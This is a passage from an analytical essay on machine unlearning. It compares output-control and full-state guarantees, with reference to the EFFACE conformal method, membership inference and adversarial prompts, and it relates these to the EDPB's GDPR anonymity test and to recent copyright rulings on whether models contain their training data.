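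Alkhatib and colleagues acknowledge that returning one fixed output for every forgotten input would make those inputs easy to identify. They conclude that operators should use "statistically principled methods" instead of crude rules. But in the calculation above, the higher failure rate is enough to reveal the deletion even without a fixed output.

Results in *Conformal Unlearning* suggest that this happens in practice. The operator removed five clusters of similar images from a 100-class subset of ImageNet. EFFACE, the method the paper proposes, trains a model to leave the true label out of its prediction sets for forgotten images and keep it in the sets for retained ones.

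| Model | Miscoverage on forgotten training images | Miscoverage on new images of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 9% | 9% |
| Certified unlearning | 8% | 8% |
| EFFACE, using training images | 29% | 33% |
| EFFACE, using other images of the same kind | 33% | 37% |

EFFACE meets its own standard but not the retraining standard. An observer may still find it hard to tell which images the original model trained on, because EFFACE makes the model fail on new images of the same kind too. In another network, accuracy was 17.4% on both the forgotten images and the new ones. These failures may be acceptable when the forgotten group is a product category, but when it is one person's photographs, they can reveal that the person asked for deletion.

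The paper also reports that a membership inference attack barely beat guessing against EFFACE. This is weak evidence of privacy, because the attack did no better against another method that left accuracy unchanged on the training images it was supposed to forget. The attack probably could not detect membership even in a model that had forgotten nothing.

Alkhatib and colleagues suggest that operators could control membership inference in the same way, by treating "was in the training data" as a label that the attack should get wrong. Brimhall and colleagues found that unusually low membership scores can reveal a deletion, so this approach still needs a reference to compare scores against.

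An operator can sometimes reduce harmful outputs without revealing deletions by using a rule that doesn't depend on deletion requests. For example, a system might refuse to discuss any private individual's health. If the retrained reference model uses the same rule, the refusals are post-processing, so the output guarantee still holds.

### Typical queries and adversarial ones

An output-control certificate applies to queries like those in the calibration set. It requires the calibration and test examples to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. An adversary who searches for a prompt that defeats the control violates this condition.

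For example, suppose one in a thousand typical prompts always makes a model reveal Alice's address. The average leak rate is 0.1%, so the model meets a 1% limit, but anyone who finds one of those prompts gets the address every time.

Alkhatib and colleagues call this limitation "substantive but methodologically manageable", and cite methods that allow for a difference between calibration data and later queries. *Conformal Unlearning* describes one that subtracts a penalty from the guaranteed coverage. The penalty grows with the total variation distance between the scores with and without swapping a calibration record for the new query. This works for modest changes, such as a gradual shift in what customers ask. For prompts an adversary chooses because they are unusual, the penalty can approach 1, leaving no guarantee.

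Even without an adversary, an average leak rate can hide serious leaks. A 1% rate over 1,000 people's records could mean a 1% risk for each person or certain exposure for ten of them. At one million queries, the same rate would produce about 10,000 leaks. An (ε, δ) output guarantee has to hold for every forget set and every sequence of queries, which makes it much harder to achieve but much more useful against an adversary.

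Another objection is that an operator has to choose g in advance and may overlook a harm. Alkhatib and colleagues reply that an explicit choice at least shows which harm the operator has tested for. That is a good reason to publish such tests, but they don't replace a guarantee that also covers outputs nobody thought to grade.

### Three aims

Part of the dispute disappears once the aims are separate. The table assumes that each guarantee holds for a single release.

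| Aim | Full-state guarantee | Output guarantee | Output control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide whether a record was in the training data | Yes, up to ε and δ | Yes, from people who see only outputs | No, and a high β may reveal the deletion |
| Stop the system producing certain content | Only as far as retraining would | Only as far as retraining would | Yes, up to the certified rate on typical queries |
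| Prove to an outsider that the operator did not use the data | No, without evidence of how the operator produced the system | No | No |

Output control covers only a model's predictions, so it cannot prove that the forget set was not used in training. *Conformal Unlearning* says that a model needs no unlearning if it already fails often enough on the forget set. For the same reason, forged training logs are not a problem for output control. Alkhatib and colleagues add that anyone with labelled test data can check the operator's claim. But the test data must resemble the forget set, so someone has to keep or collect data similar to what the operator was supposed to delete.

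Alkhatib and colleagues still want researchers to consider the parameters. They call output control and protection against attacks on the weights "necessary and complementary". Keeping both is better than replacing one definition with the other, though in doing so they concede that output control alone isn't enough for deletion requests about personal data.

### Erasure under data protection law

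Article 17 of the GDPR gives people the right to have an operator erase their personal data in certain circumstances, for example when they withdraw consent and there is no other legal ground for using the data. It doesn't mention trained models or retraining, so whether a model has to change after an erasure request depends partly on whether the model contains personal data.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, addressed that question at the request of the Irish authority. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) doesn't define erasure, but it gives a test for deciding when a model is anonymous and so outside the GDPR. Two likelihoods must both be insignificant for every person whose data helped to train the model:

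- that someone could extract the person's data directly from the model
- that someone could obtain the data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident.

Regulators have to consider all the means that the operator or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. This includes what could happen if the model leaked or somebody reused it in an unintended way.

Output control addresses only the second likelihood. The EDPB notes that it may make queries safer without reducing the risk of direct extraction, and warns that personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters. The two-weight model with Alice's record hidden in its digits would pass every query-based test, but it would fail the EDPB's test if someone could reasonably obtain and read the weights.

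A low average leak rate may not satisfy the second condition either, because the likelihood has to be insignificant for each person. The EDPB says that successful tests against well-known attacks are evidence only of resistance to those attacks.

The test doesn't use a retrained model as its standard. A model retrained perfectly without Alice's record could still reveal Bob's, in which case it would not be anonymous. Retraining would probably stop the model from revealing Alice's own record, but other people's records may also contain facts about her.

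Alkhatib and colleagues discuss the objection that data protection law concerns how operators use data, not just what models output. They reply that unlearning has purposes beyond the GDPR and that work on the parameters can address the legal requirement. The EDPB's position is somewhat more favourable to their view than the objection suggests. If an operator trains a model unlawfully but then makes it truly anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR no longer applies to the model's operation, as long as that operation involves no personal data. The operator doesn't have to show that the data were never used, but does have to consider access to the weights as well as the outputs.

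The conclusion can also depend on who has access. The EDPB allows regulators to expect different levels of testing for a public model and one that only employees can use. Regulators decide case by case, so the opinion sets no numerical threshold comparable to ε or β.

### Does a model contain the works it was trained on?

Copyright courts have faced a similar question about parameters and outputs, and two rulings in November 2025 gave different answers.

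GEMA, a society that collects fees for songwriters, sued OpenAI in Munich over lyrics by nine German authors. GEMA argued that ChatGPT's models had memorised the lyrics and that simple prompts returned large parts of them word for word, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). The court largely agreed. As Meese explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (2025), it held that OpenAI reproduced the lyrics twice in the legal sense, by memorising them in the model and by delivering them to users. The exception for text and data mining did not cover the memorised lyrics.

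According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the court was convinced that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in the models, and it did not need to find a file of lyrics inside them. The outputs therefore served as evidence about the parameters, but storing the lyrics in the parameters was a separate infringement. If OpenAI had only filtered the lyrics out of ChatGPT's answers, the reproduction in the parameters would have remained. Retraining without the lyrics might not solve the problem either, if the model could still memorise them from quotations on other pages.

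Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over the image generator Stable Diffusion. The High Court found that the model's weights were the product of patterns learned in training and that the model "does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory).

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Getty argued that the weights counted as an "infringing copy" because making them in the United Kingdom would have infringed its copyright. It did not argue, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) points out, that Stable Diffusion was a copy of its pictures or stored any copies. The Munich court had evidence that users could retrieve lyrics, but in the London case neither side described the model as storing the pictures. The London ruling therefore only weakly supports a general claim that models never contain their training data.

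Access also matters in the London case. Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that Stability's weights enter the United Kingdom only when users download the model, while the weights for the web version stay on servers abroad. If Getty wins its appeal, the download could infringe under this part of the law, but the firm expects that the web version probably would not, even though it uses the same weights.

Neither dispute was over by late 2026. OpenAI's appeal was pending before the Higher Regional Court in Munich. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty got permission to appeal in December 2025, on the argument that an "infringing copy" need not involve an actual copy. Its case was due before the Court of Appeal in November 2026, but according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, the appeal would leave other questions open.

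The Court of Justice of the European Union also has its first case on generative AI, brought by the Hungarian publisher Like Company against Google. On 3 November 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) advised the court not to answer the questions about training, because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles. Szpunar nevertheless gave his views on training, some of them provisional, and concluded that training on protected works involves acts of reproduction. His advice does not bind the court.

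Szpunar wanted the court to focus on articles that Gemini retrieves from the web when answering a question. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) summarises his view that this retrieval and reuse can infringe publishers' rights in certain circumstances. An operator could face such a claim even if the model had never been trained on the article, so unlearning in the parameters would not prevent it.
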